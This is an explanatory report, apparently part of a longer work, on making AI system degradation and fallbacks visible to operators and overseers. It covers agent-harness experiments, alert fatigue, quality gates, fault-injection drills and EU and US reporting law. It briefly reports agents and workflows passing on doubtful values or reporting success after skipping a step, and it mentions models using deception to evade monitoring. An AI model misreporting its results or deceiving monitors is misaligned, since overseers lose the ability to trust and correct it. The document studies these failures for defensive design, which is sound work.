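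An error message that explains what was wrong can also help the agent recover. In another test, agents used nine real APIs with documentation that contained one wrong filter name. Without protection, they gave the right count in 3.5% of runs. When the harness rejected the unknown name and listed the valid ones, the agents could rewrite the query, and 70.8% of their answers were right. This check couldn't help when the filter name was valid but the documentation gave the wrong date format. The harness caught most of those faults by changing the filter's value and checking whether the count changed, but the agents then usually left the question unanswered.

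A simpler remedy is to send every request twice and use the second response. Dip and colleagues tried this on a set of tasks that included bookings, payments and messages. When a fault affected only the first call, agents completed 60.4% of tasks this way, compared with 47.6% when the harness repeated only suspect calls and added a warning if the problem remained. Sending everything twice helped little when faults persisted, and it can repeat actions that aren't safe to repeat. With this method, agents repeated an action 2.36 times per run on average, compared with 0.24 with the harness checks.

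### When a signal is enough

Dip and colleagues' agents faced a believable wrong number on every attempt. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on faults that were easier to handle, which helps explain the near-perfect fault scores in their results. Code around the tools absorbed most of the faults, and most of the rest were explicit errors. Agents could easily overcome these by calling again, since each new call had its own independent chance of a fault and nearly always succeeded. Only about one call in 500 gave the agent truncated, malformed or empty data, so an agent that made ten calls would meet such data in about 2% of tasks. Even if the bad data ruined the answer every time, the fault score would fall only from 1 to about 0.98.

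In the main test by Sethi and colleagues, an explicit error was enough for agents to report honestly, but in the test by Dip and colleagues, a warning from the harness had little effect on most agents. One likely reason is that the warning came with a number the agent could still report, while the error came without one. A normal error message both discloses the failure and withholds the value, so its success doesn't show that disclosure alone is enough. Attaching an error status to a believable number would help to separate the two effects, but none of the three experiments did this.

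Permission to abstain seems to be enough when the fault is visible in the data, as with a redacted balance. The status line worked in that case without extra checks because the model could already detect that the value was unusable and only needed an instruction to say so. When the data looks normal, permission has little effect until a separate check supplies evidence of the fault, and even then only some models abstain reliably.

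Enforcement by the harness is the safest choice when a wrong answer would do serious harm and the check is exact. This is a simple quality gate, a design covered in a later section. If the check often raises false alarms, withholding will also block good data. When Dip and colleagues withheld results that had failed less certain checks, agents completed slightly fewer tasks (32.1%) than when they received a warning instead (33.5%). For those checks, it seems better to leave the data visible and tell the agent why it may be wrong.

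## Reasons to hide degradation, and how people respond to seeing it

A harness can stop an AI agent from passing on a doubtful number, but nobody has that much control over what a person does with a warning. People may act on it, but engineers who prefer to hide faults worry that they will ignore it or stop using the system. These engineers also argue that most faults need no human attention, that programs are easier to write when the services they rely on look simple, and that detailed error reports help attackers.

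### Faults that need no attention

Suppose a claimant uploads a form to an insurer's website, the connection drops for half a second and a retry succeeds. A message about the dropped connection would interrupt her without giving her anything to act on. Most users want a service to keep working, and here the retry produces the same result as an uninterrupted upload.

Health researchers use fallbacks for a similar reason. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends planning a fallback so that patients keep receiving the intervention when the AI fails. In the Oralytics study, for example, a fallback decision took over whenever the algorithm couldn't retrieve the data it needed. Without such a plan, staff may improvise and leave no record. The paper also recommends a monitoring system that records inputs, outputs and errors, so that staff can see failures that patients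 needn't notice and researchers can later reconstruct what happened.

This arrangement suits transient faults. Hiding a retry from the claimant is defensible, but the operator still needs a count of retries, because a rising count may be the only early sign of a loose cable.

Hiding is harder to defend when the fallback gives worse results. The insurer's keyword rules sent 12% of letters to the wrong department, compared with 5% for the model they replaced, and the people who wrote those letters might have wanted to know. Users like smooth service, but that is also weak evidence that it's good for them. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants. Interfaces that made people think harder about AI recommendations reduced overreliance, but participants rated them less favourably than simpler ones.

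### Simple interfaces and error messages

Simplicity is a stronger reason for hiding degradation when the people it is hidden from are programmers. Suppose a program relies on five services, and each can be working normally, degraded in one of three ways, or down. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible combinations, far more than anyone will test. If every service masks its degraded modes, only 2⁵ = 32 remain.

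Most of that saving is possible without hiding degradation. Each service can add one standard field to its response that marks the result as normal or degraded. A program that doesn't need the field can ignore it or pass it on, and a later program or a person can decide what to do. The kind of code Parris found logs a failed save but returns the status "ok", so the calling program has no sign of the failure to act on or pass on.

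An attacker can learn from a detailed error message which software a service runs, or that a weaker fallback has replaced one of its defences. This is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but operators need them to make repairs. A common compromise is to show the user a short message with a reference number and put the details in a protected log. When the fault affects a security filter, even the short message may reveal too much, and it seems reasonable to tell users nothing until the operator has fixed it. A supplier could also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing failures, so an auditor should be able to see the log in confidence.

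### Why operators ignore alerts

An operator can have the opposite problem of too much information. Suppose the insurer's software handles 10,000 requests a day and 1% of the results are degraded. A detector catches 90% of the degraded results but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the healthy ones:

true alerts = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 90

false alerts = 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 495

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15%, are true. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 19.5 hours. An operator who dismisses every alert without checking would be right about 85% of the time.

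The detector's alerts are more likely to be true when degradation is common. If 10% of results are degraded one day, it produces 900 true alerts and 450 false ones, so two thirds are true. But by then, the operator may have spent months learning to ignore it.

Studies of medical staff suggest that people disregard recommendations when there are too many or when engaging with them is too demanding. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) cite research on clinical software in which large numbers of recommendations caused alert fatigue and substantially reduced how often people accepted them. They also cite a study of radiologists using AI tools, in which those in two of three departments found the AI's recommendations so demanding to engage with that they stopped considering them.

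Fatigue can also occur without false alarms. In an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues, participants made a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always appropriate. Among those who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, acceptance of constant advice still declined over time. Even good messages take effort to evaluate, so a more accurate detector would solve only part of the insurer's problem.

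The insurer could raise the detector's threshold. Suppose the stricter setting catches 60% of degraded results and raises false alarms on 0.5% of healthy ones. The operator then gets about 110 alerts a day, of which 55% are true, and can check them in under four hours. But the detector misses 40 degraded results a day instead of 10. These will tend to be the mildest cases, and because a gradual decline starts with mild cases, the operator will learn about it later.

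Grouping alerts can work much better, depending on where the faults are. Suppose the requests are forms from 20 scanners, 500 from each. At the original setting, a healthy scanner produces about 25 false alerts a day. If all 100 degraded results come from one scanner, that scanner produces 90 true alerts and 20 false ones. The insurer could notify the operator only when a scanner has more than 45 detections in a day, which would almost never happen by chance with a healthy scanner. Instead of 585 alerts, the operator would get one that identifies the faulty scanner.

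If the 100 degraded results were spread evenly over the 20 scanners, each scanner would produce about 29 detections and none would reach 45. The operator could still tell from the daily total that something was wrong, but not where. The total would be 585, well above the 500 expected from a healthy system, and chance typically moves the total by only about 22.

Neither kind of grouped report identifies the affected claims, and both could miss a single serious error. Alert fatigue is a good reason to keep most detections off the operator's screen, but the insurer should still log each one so that staff can find and correct the affected decisions later.

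### People who abandon a better system

The best experimental evidence for hiding errors comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, participants played a business school admissions officer and forecast how well real applicants had gone on to do. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Participants first saw the model's performance on 15 applicants, their own performance, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

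The model forecast better than people in every study. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error on the student task, and 90% to 97% more on a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even if they had watched it beat them. Seeing human errors had no significant effect on people's willingness to bet on a human.

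When people who saw both sets of forecasts are compared with people who never saw the model's, the published test statistics imply a correlation between seeing the model's forecasts and betting against it of about 0.38 in the first study, but only 0.12 to 0.15 in the two airline studies. Seeing the model's forecasts also lowered confidence in it. In the first study, confidence averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

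Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people are much more willing to use an algorithm when they don't see it err. In the airline task, anyone who rejected the model roughly doubled their expected error, so hiding the model's mistakes would have helped many participants.

However, it would have helped them by preserving a false belief. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it managed only 6. People who had seen its results expected about 15, though their estimates of its average error were slightly too pessimistic. The false belief led to good choices only because the model was better than its users. A degraded system may no longer be better, and someone who has never seen it fail has no reason to check. The study therefore supports hiding a good system's ordinary errors more than hiding a decline.

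*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that algorithm aversion disappears as the AI's reported error gets smaller or the human's gets larger. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found that people responded gradually to errors by generative AI. The 577 US participants watched an AI attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They could then bid to use it themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded.

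The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. They fell by about a fifth as the success rate participants had seen fell from 90% to 50%, so nothing suggests that people abandoned the tool in a panic. Mistakes on easy diagrams didn't put people off significantly more than mistakes on hard ones. But every group saw at least one error, so the experiment can't measure the effect of the first error, which may be the largest.

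A developer who fears algorithm aversion can also give users some control instead of hiding the algorithm's errors. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

### Explaining why the system errs

Another option is to show the errors and explain them. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) tested this in three studies with students at Cameron University. The students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

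The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they weren't warranted. An operator could use an explanation to keep people using a good system after a visible error, or to calm the users of a bad one. Explaining an error is more honest than hiding it, but it doesn't help people tell good systems from bad ones.

More recent experiments also give little reason to expect explanations alone to improve decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When an explanation was added, accuracy was 48.8%, but participants were more confident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explaining the AI's uncertainty, explaining its verdict and giving no explanation. Participants' average confidence in their decisions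 was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale, and their reported reliance hardly differed either.

Telling users what they can do next may be more useful. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends giving people a way forward after an error, arguing that this makes them more patient with the system. This is design advice, not an experimental result, but it fits the insurer's case. "We couldn't read the treatment date, so please check it" gives the claimant a task that could fix the problem, unlike a paragraph about date formats.

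### Whether notices improve decisions

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five earlier studies and found that users often can't spot a failing system by themselves, so notices may be needed. In one study, people chose chess moves with AI advice, and for one group the advice fell from 80% to 20% reliable after the twentieth of 30 trials. This group chose good moves 70% of the time just before the change, 21% over the next five trials and 33% over the last five. The moves they picked before seeing the advice got no worse, so the loss came from following it. The chess study compared a fall in advice quality with a rise, and it didn't test whether a warning would have helped.

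Professional experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. In another of the studies, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years in dermatology judged 24 cases, five of them with wrong AI advice. On those five, their accuracy fell from 51% before the advice to 44% after it. In a similar test, the accuracy of people without such training who judged works of art fell from 51% to 34%.

Other experiments suggest why hidden faults go unnoticed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they could earn money by being accurate. In Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi's *CRiDiT* (2026), a small test of a chatbot over 15 sessions, users' estimated trust didn't change after 16 of 25 events that degraded the system.

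The clearest test of notices comes from Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. In their puzzle, a person describes a piece and an AI places it on a board that the person usually can't see. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each move. The groups saw the same moves but received different information:

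| What participants received | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| A message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description, plus a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, plus a hedge whenever the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

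People who saw only the original message couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped them catch errors with almost no downside. An expression of doubt, or hedge, did the same when the researchers added it only to moves they knew were wrong.

A real system can't identify which of its moves are wrong. When the hedges followed the model's uncertainty, they reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 percentage points compared with the description alone, but they also reduced acceptance of correct moves by 18 points. This trade-off worsens as a system becomes more accurate. If 90 of every 100 moves were correct and people responded in the same way, the hedges would prevent less than one acceptance of a wrong move and about 17 acceptances of correct moves.

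GPT-4.1, the model that placed the pieces, is old, but the uncertainty of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 was also a poor predictor of their errors. Participants judged recordings, and their choices had no consequences for them. Still, the result is a serious objection to the idea that more warnings are always better.

Hedges in ordinary answers have a similar weakness. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time, but answers without one were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

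A notice about a fallback differs from a hedge because it reports that the fallback definitely ran, without indicating whether the result is wrong. If the insurer had labelled every letter that the keyword rules sorted, all the labels would have been true, but 88% of the labelled letters would have been in the right department. Staff who rechecked all of them would have found about one mistake in every eight letters. Rechecking may be worthwhile for letters about urgent treatment and a waste of time for changes of address.

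None of these experiments told users that a fallback had taken over. Wolczynski and colleagues came closest by testing an AI that openly withheld its advice on some decisions. They chose those decisions at random and kept the quality of the advice constant, so any effect came from the experience of using a selective adviser. Seeing these gaps in the service made people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance more likely to accept the advice they did get, and exploratory results suggest that their decisions also became more accurate. People who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept the advice less often.

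Better self-knowledge doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In one of the studies that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial helped people with poor self-assessment judge their own performance on logic problems more accurately, reducing their average error from 1.67 to 1.14. But it didn't measurably change how often people got the right answer when the AI's advice was wrong. Evidence that a notice improves what people believe about a system, or about themselves, is therefore not enough to show that the notice is useful.

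General suspicion is also a poor substitute. In the art study, people who coped best with wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right (correlation −0.42). A vague banner such as "AI can make mistakes" may encourage this kind of suspicion, since it gives people no way to tell which answers to doubt.

### Users who have to take over

These results make it easier to defend hiding minor faults from people who only receive a service. They apply less well to professionals who both use a system and control it, such as pilots, who must respond when an aircraft's software goes wrong.

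Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, discuss the two fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had software meant to smooth out differences between it and earlier 737s, and the manufacturer insisted that pilots moving from the earlier models needed no extra training. Neither pilots nor airlines knew the software existed, so the pilots could not have prepared for it to push the aircraft into a dive. The software hid a design difference rather than a fault, but the argument for hiding it was the familiar one that users would get a simpler and more uniform product.

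A claims handler who makes decisions with the insurer's classifier is in a similar position on a smaller scale. If the classifier is down and a cruder rule supplies the score, the handler needs to know about the fallback, even if the claimant doesn't, because the handler is the last person who can correct a mistake.

The claimant's interest in knowing that a fallback decided her claim depends on the outcome. She loses nothing by not knowing if the claim was approved. If it was rejected, though, she might have appealed had she known, so the insurer's silence could cost her the payment.

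## Designs and rules that keep degradation visible to overseers

A claimant may not need to know that a fallback is running, but the people who oversee the system do. A designer can inform them without interrupting the service. The insurer's letter sorter lost accuracy when a hospital group changed the layout of its letters, then ran on keyword rules for ten days. Its performance curve would have been the same whether or not anyone knew. A better version would do the same work and leave a record at each step.

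### One letter through the design

Every morning, staff check 50 of the previous day's letters by hand. At the model's normal accuracy of 95%, they find two or three sent to the wrong department. The insurer has set a limit of seven errors. On the morning after the layout change, staff find 12, so the program switches from the model to the keyword rules. With this limit, chance alone would trigger a switch less than once a year, while a fall to 75% accuracy would trigger one about 95% of the time.

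At eleven o'clock the insurer receives a letter from a customer asking it to pay for a knee operation. The rules find the word "operation" and send the letter to the department that approves treatment. They attach a label, "sorted by keyword rules", which the department's staff can see and its software can read.

The label is more useful if the insurer has also decided what the rules may do. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, argues that a degraded mode needs an explicit boundary and shouldn't count as normal operation with lower performance. The keyword rules can't read handwriting, so while they run, the program sends a clerk the 50 or so handwritten letters that arrive each day. If the clerk gets them all right, overall accuracy rises from 88% to 93%.

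The program logs the reason for the switch (12 errors in 50), the time, the versions of the model and the rules, and the reference number of every letter the rules sort. Staff add the cause after looking at the 12 errors. They can use the list of letters to recheck the ones about urgent treatment first. The program logs the time again when the model returns, so staff can see how long the rules were in use.

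When the model times out on a single letter, the rules sort that letter. The program logs this too, but it alerts the operator only if it happens more than 20 times in a day, because operators ignore alerts when there are too many. If the whole system switches to the rules, the program alerts the operator at once. The alert includes the reason for the switch, the limits of the rules and a warning that the rules have no backup, so that nobody takes them offline for maintenance.

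The model kept responding throughout, so the program can't treat a response as a sign that it's safe to switch back. Staff retrain the model on the new layout and let it sort a day's letters while the rules still decide where they go. If the model gets at least 94% of a hand-checked sample right, a named manager approves the return. The robot survey similarly recommends resuming only after someone has resolved the condition and renewed the system's authority to act. It also recommends limiting repeated automatic recovery attempts. The Azure storage server that crashed, rebooted and was counted as healthy again had neither safeguard.

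| Recipient | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Claimant | Nothing, unless a handwritten letter takes longer, in which case a notice of the delay |
| Department's software | The letter, with a field that marks it as sorted by the rules |
| Operator | One alert with the reason, the limits and the lack of a backup, then a daily count |
| Auditor | The log, the limits in force at the time and the results of the check before the return |

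### Circuit breakers and quality gates

The experimental evidence covers only parts of such a design. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents, 97 from public records of open-source projects and 53 from companies. All involved systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool and a language model. In 51% of the incidents, the system passed its health checks while producing wrong output. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

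In one case, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's search index with a new embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. Nobody updated the software that converted users' questions, so it still used the old model. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search tool kept returning the usual number of documents. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days, until a user complained.

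To test remedies, Paul and Nandy built a system with six components and designed 23 faults, one for each type of failure they had found. They ran each fault 100 times with and without each remedy.

A circuit breaker stops sending requests to a component that keeps failing. In this experiment, it opened after five failures in 30 seconds and stayed open for 30 seconds. During that time, components that depended on the failing one received a prepared fallback response instead of waiting. The average number of components that a failure reached fell from 3.8 to 0.4. The breaker hides the fault from the user, but the fallback response can be labelled, and operators can count how often the breaker opens.

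The breaker's threshold has to suit the traffic. The insurer's sorter handles 1,000 letters in an eight-hour day, or about one every 29 seconds. A breaker that opens only after five failures in 30 seconds would stay closed even if every letter failed. On a busier service, a fault that causes four failures every 30 seconds could continue indefinitely without opening it. The program should therefore log every failure, whether or not the breaker opens.

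Breakers usually count error codes, which most AI failures don't produce. Paul and Nandy advise also monitoring the quality of the content with quality gates, which are checks between two components. One gate in their system required an average similarity of at least 0.62 between the question and the retrieved documents, and would have stopped the faulty index, which scored 0.41. Another compared the final answer with the documents. Together the gates caught 73% of silent degradation before it reached users.

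The gates added a median of 120 milliseconds to each request. For services that can't tolerate the delay, Paul and Nandy suggest blocking answers only when the stakes are high, and otherwise letting them through and logging the problem for the operator. With logging alone, the operator learns of a doubtful answer after the user has received it without a warning. That may be acceptable for a film recommendation, but not for a medical dose.

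Systems with at least three of the paper's five remedies recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems that only had basic monitoring. The comparison overstates the remedies' benefit, since most companies already use automatic retries and the baseline systems didn't. Paul and Nandy acknowledge this, and also that they tested only one architecture, outside live service. The 73% applies to faults they designed themselves, and they don't report how often the gates blocked good answers. Their collection includes only incidents that affected users or alerted an engineer, so it excludes any fault that a system masked completely.

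### A router that logs every detour

Bholani (2026), in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, makes logging part of recovery. The design represents an agent's tools as points in a graph and gives each connection a weight. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method, finds the path with the lowest total weight from the request to the finished task. When a tool fails, the router sets the weights of that tool's connections to infinity and recalculates. If another path exists, the router takes it and logs the detour. Otherwise, it passes the problem to a language model, which decides how to scale back the goal.

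In one example, the lowest-cost way to refund a customer and confirm the refund uses the payment company Stripe and an email, at a total cost of 4. If both fail, the router switches to another payment company, Razorpay, and a text message, at a cost of 6, without needing a rule for that combination of failures. Eight tools that can each be up or down have 256 possible combinations, and a programmer who writes fallback rules by hand will probably cover only the common ones.

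Bholani ran 19 scenarios in customer support, travel booking and content moderation. The router handled all 19 correctly. A conventional workflow with hand-written fallbacks handled 16 and failed silently in the other three, each time because several tools were down at once. In one, email and text messages were both unavailable, and the workflow issued a refund, skipped the confirmation and reported success.

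An agent that consulted a language model at every step also handled all 19 correctly, with no silent failures. The router's advantage over this agent is therefore that it needed fewer calls to the language model, 9 instead of 123. Both leave a record of each recovery.

According to Bholani, every failure ends in either a logged detour or an explicit escalation. This holds only for failures that the router detects through timeouts, error responses or refused connections. The scenarios used simulated tools, a scripted language model and monitors that never made mistakes, and no tool returned wrong data. In the main test by Sethi and colleagues, AI agents already reported explicit errors honestly, so the router automates the easier part of the problem.

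Bholani also proposes adjusting the costs during live use, according to each tool's price, speed, error rate, remaining quota and availability. The formula does not account for whether results are correct, so a cheap, fast tool that returned wrong answers with a success status would keep receiving traffic. To prevent this, a designer could add a quality gate after each tool and count the gate's rejections as errors.

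### Breaking things on purpose

Monitors can also fail, and the robot survey lists incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interruptions and too many alerts among the reasons. A broken monitor is hard to notice because it looks like a working monitor with nothing to report. Wu discovered only after deliberately breaking the system that 67 checks in the personal assistant did nothing.

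Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend making such sabotage routine. An organisation would inject controlled faults into realistic work and observe whether the people and programs around the AI detect and contain them, report them to the right person and recover. The paper is a perspective article and reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence that the method works.

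The same approach can test human reviewers. Suppose the insurer's claims handlers accept 98% of the classifier's recommendations. This could mean that the classifier is excellent or that the handlers have stopped reading the claims. To find out which, the insurer can plant some wrong recommendations among the real ones, since handlers who read the claims will reject most of them. The insurer has to remove the planted recommendations before anyone acts on them. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for reviewers who are formally in charge but can't in practice judge independently, for example because they have too little time or authority.

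A few successful drills prove less than they seem to. If a monitor detects all of 20 planted faults, the insurer can be 95% confident only that its detection rate is above 86%, because

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

A test that plants faults would need about 300 detections without a miss to show a detection rate above 99%. A rate that high matters for redundant systems, where even a few undetected first failures greatly shorten the expected life. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault that the testers thought to plant.

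Fallbacks need rehearsals for a similar reason. Shelby argues that a documented fallback is not a control if nobody has staffed it, kept the necessary skills or practised using it. If a bank replaces a manual process with AI and stops maintaining the old process, its fallback is "fictional", even if its risk register lists it.

The insurer could rehearse by running the keyword rules in parallel with the model and comparing the results. This harms nobody and would reveal, for instance, that the rules still send letters to a department that closed last year. But only a real switch to the rules would test whether a clerk is free to sort the handwritten letters. An hour on the rules, at 88% accuracy instead of 95%, would send about nine extra letters to the wrong department, or fewer if the clerk did turn up. That seems worth it to find out before an emergency whether a clerk is available.

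### Available and wrong

Even a well-rehearsed fallback is useless if nothing triggers it. British financial regulators require firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the most disruption they can accept, and to stay within it under severe but plausible conditions. Firms tend to measure disruption by the length of an outage. The credit model at Shelby's bank drifted as the bank took on a new group of customers, but its service was, in Shelby's phrase, "continuously available and continuously wrong". With no outage, the bank would not have breached a tolerance measured this way.

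Shelby proposes that tolerances cover correctness as well as downtime, so that the bank decides in advance how inaccurate the model can become before it counts as failed. Suppose the insurer had set a maximum outage of four hours for its letter sorter. The eleven-day incident would not have breached this tolerance, because the sorter never stopped. If the insurer had also required accuracy to stay above 85%, the first day would have been a breach, because accuracy was 75%. The ten days on the rules would still have been within tolerance.

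How well a correctness tolerance works depends on how precisely accuracy is measured. The daily check of 50 letters is good at detecting a sudden 20-point drop. If the model instead drifted from 95% to 93%, the errors would exceed the limit of seven on only about one morning in 45. To distinguish 93% from 95% reliably, staff would need to check about 1,500 letters, which would take six working weeks at the current rate. The insurer could set a second limit for the running total, but it would still learn of slow drift weeks late. Monitoring the inputs, as Shelby also recommends, can give an earlier warning, though a change in the inputs doesn't always lower accuracy.

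Shelby's wider framework sorts a firm's AI systems by how much an important service depends on them and by what happens if they fail. A system is substitutable if another model can take its place, degradable if the service can continue on a simpler path, and irreducible if there is no alternative. Critical irreducible systems need the most attention, including a plan for leaving the supplier and steps to make the board aware of the risk.

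A system can move between these categories without any change to the AI. Suppose a firm's chatbot answers most customer questions, and it is degradable because a staffed call centre could take over if it failed. If the firm then halves the call centre to save money, the chatbot may become irreducible without anyone noticing until it fails. Such cuts are tempting when the system works well, because the fallback appears to do nothing.

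Shelby supports the framework with argument and a few invented examples, but presents no data on whether firms that adopt it detect degradation sooner. The framework's classification is also coarse. Still, the point about correctness doesn't depend on the rest of the framework, because it follows from any case in which a system fails without stopping.

### Models behind an interface

Many firms rent a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and use it through an interface. They can't inspect its internals, and the supplier may change the version without notice. Shelby accepts that this makes monitoring for drift considerably harder, and doesn't say how firms and suppliers should divide the work.

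A firm can still test the answers it receives. For example, it could send the same 200 questions every night and compare the responses with known correct answers. This would reveal a large change, such as a new version that handles dates differently. It would probably have missed the start of Anthropic's routing bug in 2025, when 0.8% of requests for one model went to the wrong servers. On average, fewer than two of the 200 questions would have gone to those servers, and the model might well have answered them correctly.

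The firm depends on the supplier to disclose smaller faults. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 30 experts, points out that an AI agent may combine a model, tools and data from several companies, so another company may control the logs a supervisor needs. Practitioners seem to share the concern. In the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, practitioners added only one requirement for robustness audits to those from the literature, and it concerned external components and suppliers.

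The firm can therefore ask for a contract that requires notice of version changes and of faults above a stated size. A large bank may get such terms. A small firm probably won't, but it can write its software so that it can switch to another supplier's model, which would also protect it from outages.

### What the law requires firms to record

The EU AI Act deals with visibility mainly in two articles on high-risk systems. Article 12, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires such systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people monitor the system in use and identify situations in which it may present a risk. The article lists specific log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, and doesn't mention retries or fallbacks for other systems.

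Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations and monitor it with the aim of "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". They must also be able to override its output and stop it safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so what they demand of a particular system is open to dispute.

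If a bank's credit model failed and a cruder rule took over without the overseer's knowledge, the overseer could hardly understand the limitations of the system in use. Article 14 therefore seems to require telling overseers about substantial fallbacks, though not about every retry. Neither article requires the bank to tell the applicant.

The EU postponed these duties in 2026 because standards and national authorities weren't ready. Under the amending law (on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

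*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily show whether oversight is effective, since the law expects overseers to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI. Planting errors would be one way to test this.

Logs can also leave out the human part of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what. A log might show that the insurer's software labelled a score as coming from a fallback, but not whether the claims handler saw the label before rejecting the claim.

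The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms across the EU since January 2025. Shelby explains that AI supporting a financial service counts as information technology under DORA, so firms must include it in their resilience tests, incident reporting and supervision of suppliers. Firms must record all technology-related incidents but report only major ones to the authorities. This suits masked faults, which are often worth recording but seldom important enough to report.

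### When a masked fault becomes reportable

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The definition, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If a fallback prevents all of these outcomes, the provider doesn't have to report the fault, however close it came to causing harm.

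It may not be enough for a system to protect most people from a fault. If a bank's fallback rule kept the service running after a malfunction but unlawfully disadvantaged applicants of one ethnic group, the malfunction could have led to a breach of fundamental rights. Outcomes for other applicants and the bank's availability figures might still look normal.

A masked fault can also become part of a reportable incident later. Suppose one of two safety monitors in a hospital system fails in March and the other covers for it. In June the second monitor fails too, and a patient dies. The March failure was not reportable at the time, but it helped cause the death, and investigators will want to know who knew about it.

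According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Masking that keeps a provider from noticing an incident therefore also delays the deadline. The rule gives honest providers little reason to mask faults from themselves, but it doesn't reward them for good monitoring either.

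The same article requires providers to inform the authorities before they investigate in ways that alter the system and might affect later analysis of the causes. Automatic recovery happens long before any investigation, and a restart can erase the evidence, so a system that restarts itself should save its state first.

The page gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. But the EU postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much the duty covers before December 2027.

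Two American state laws cover the developers of the most advanced models, so they would not apply to the insurer. The Paypers, a trade publication, summarises both in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

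Most of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Developers must also report a model that uses deception to get around their controls or monitoring, even if no one has been harmed. This applies only outside tests designed to provoke the deception, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers would not have to report an ordinary server fault that a backup handled.

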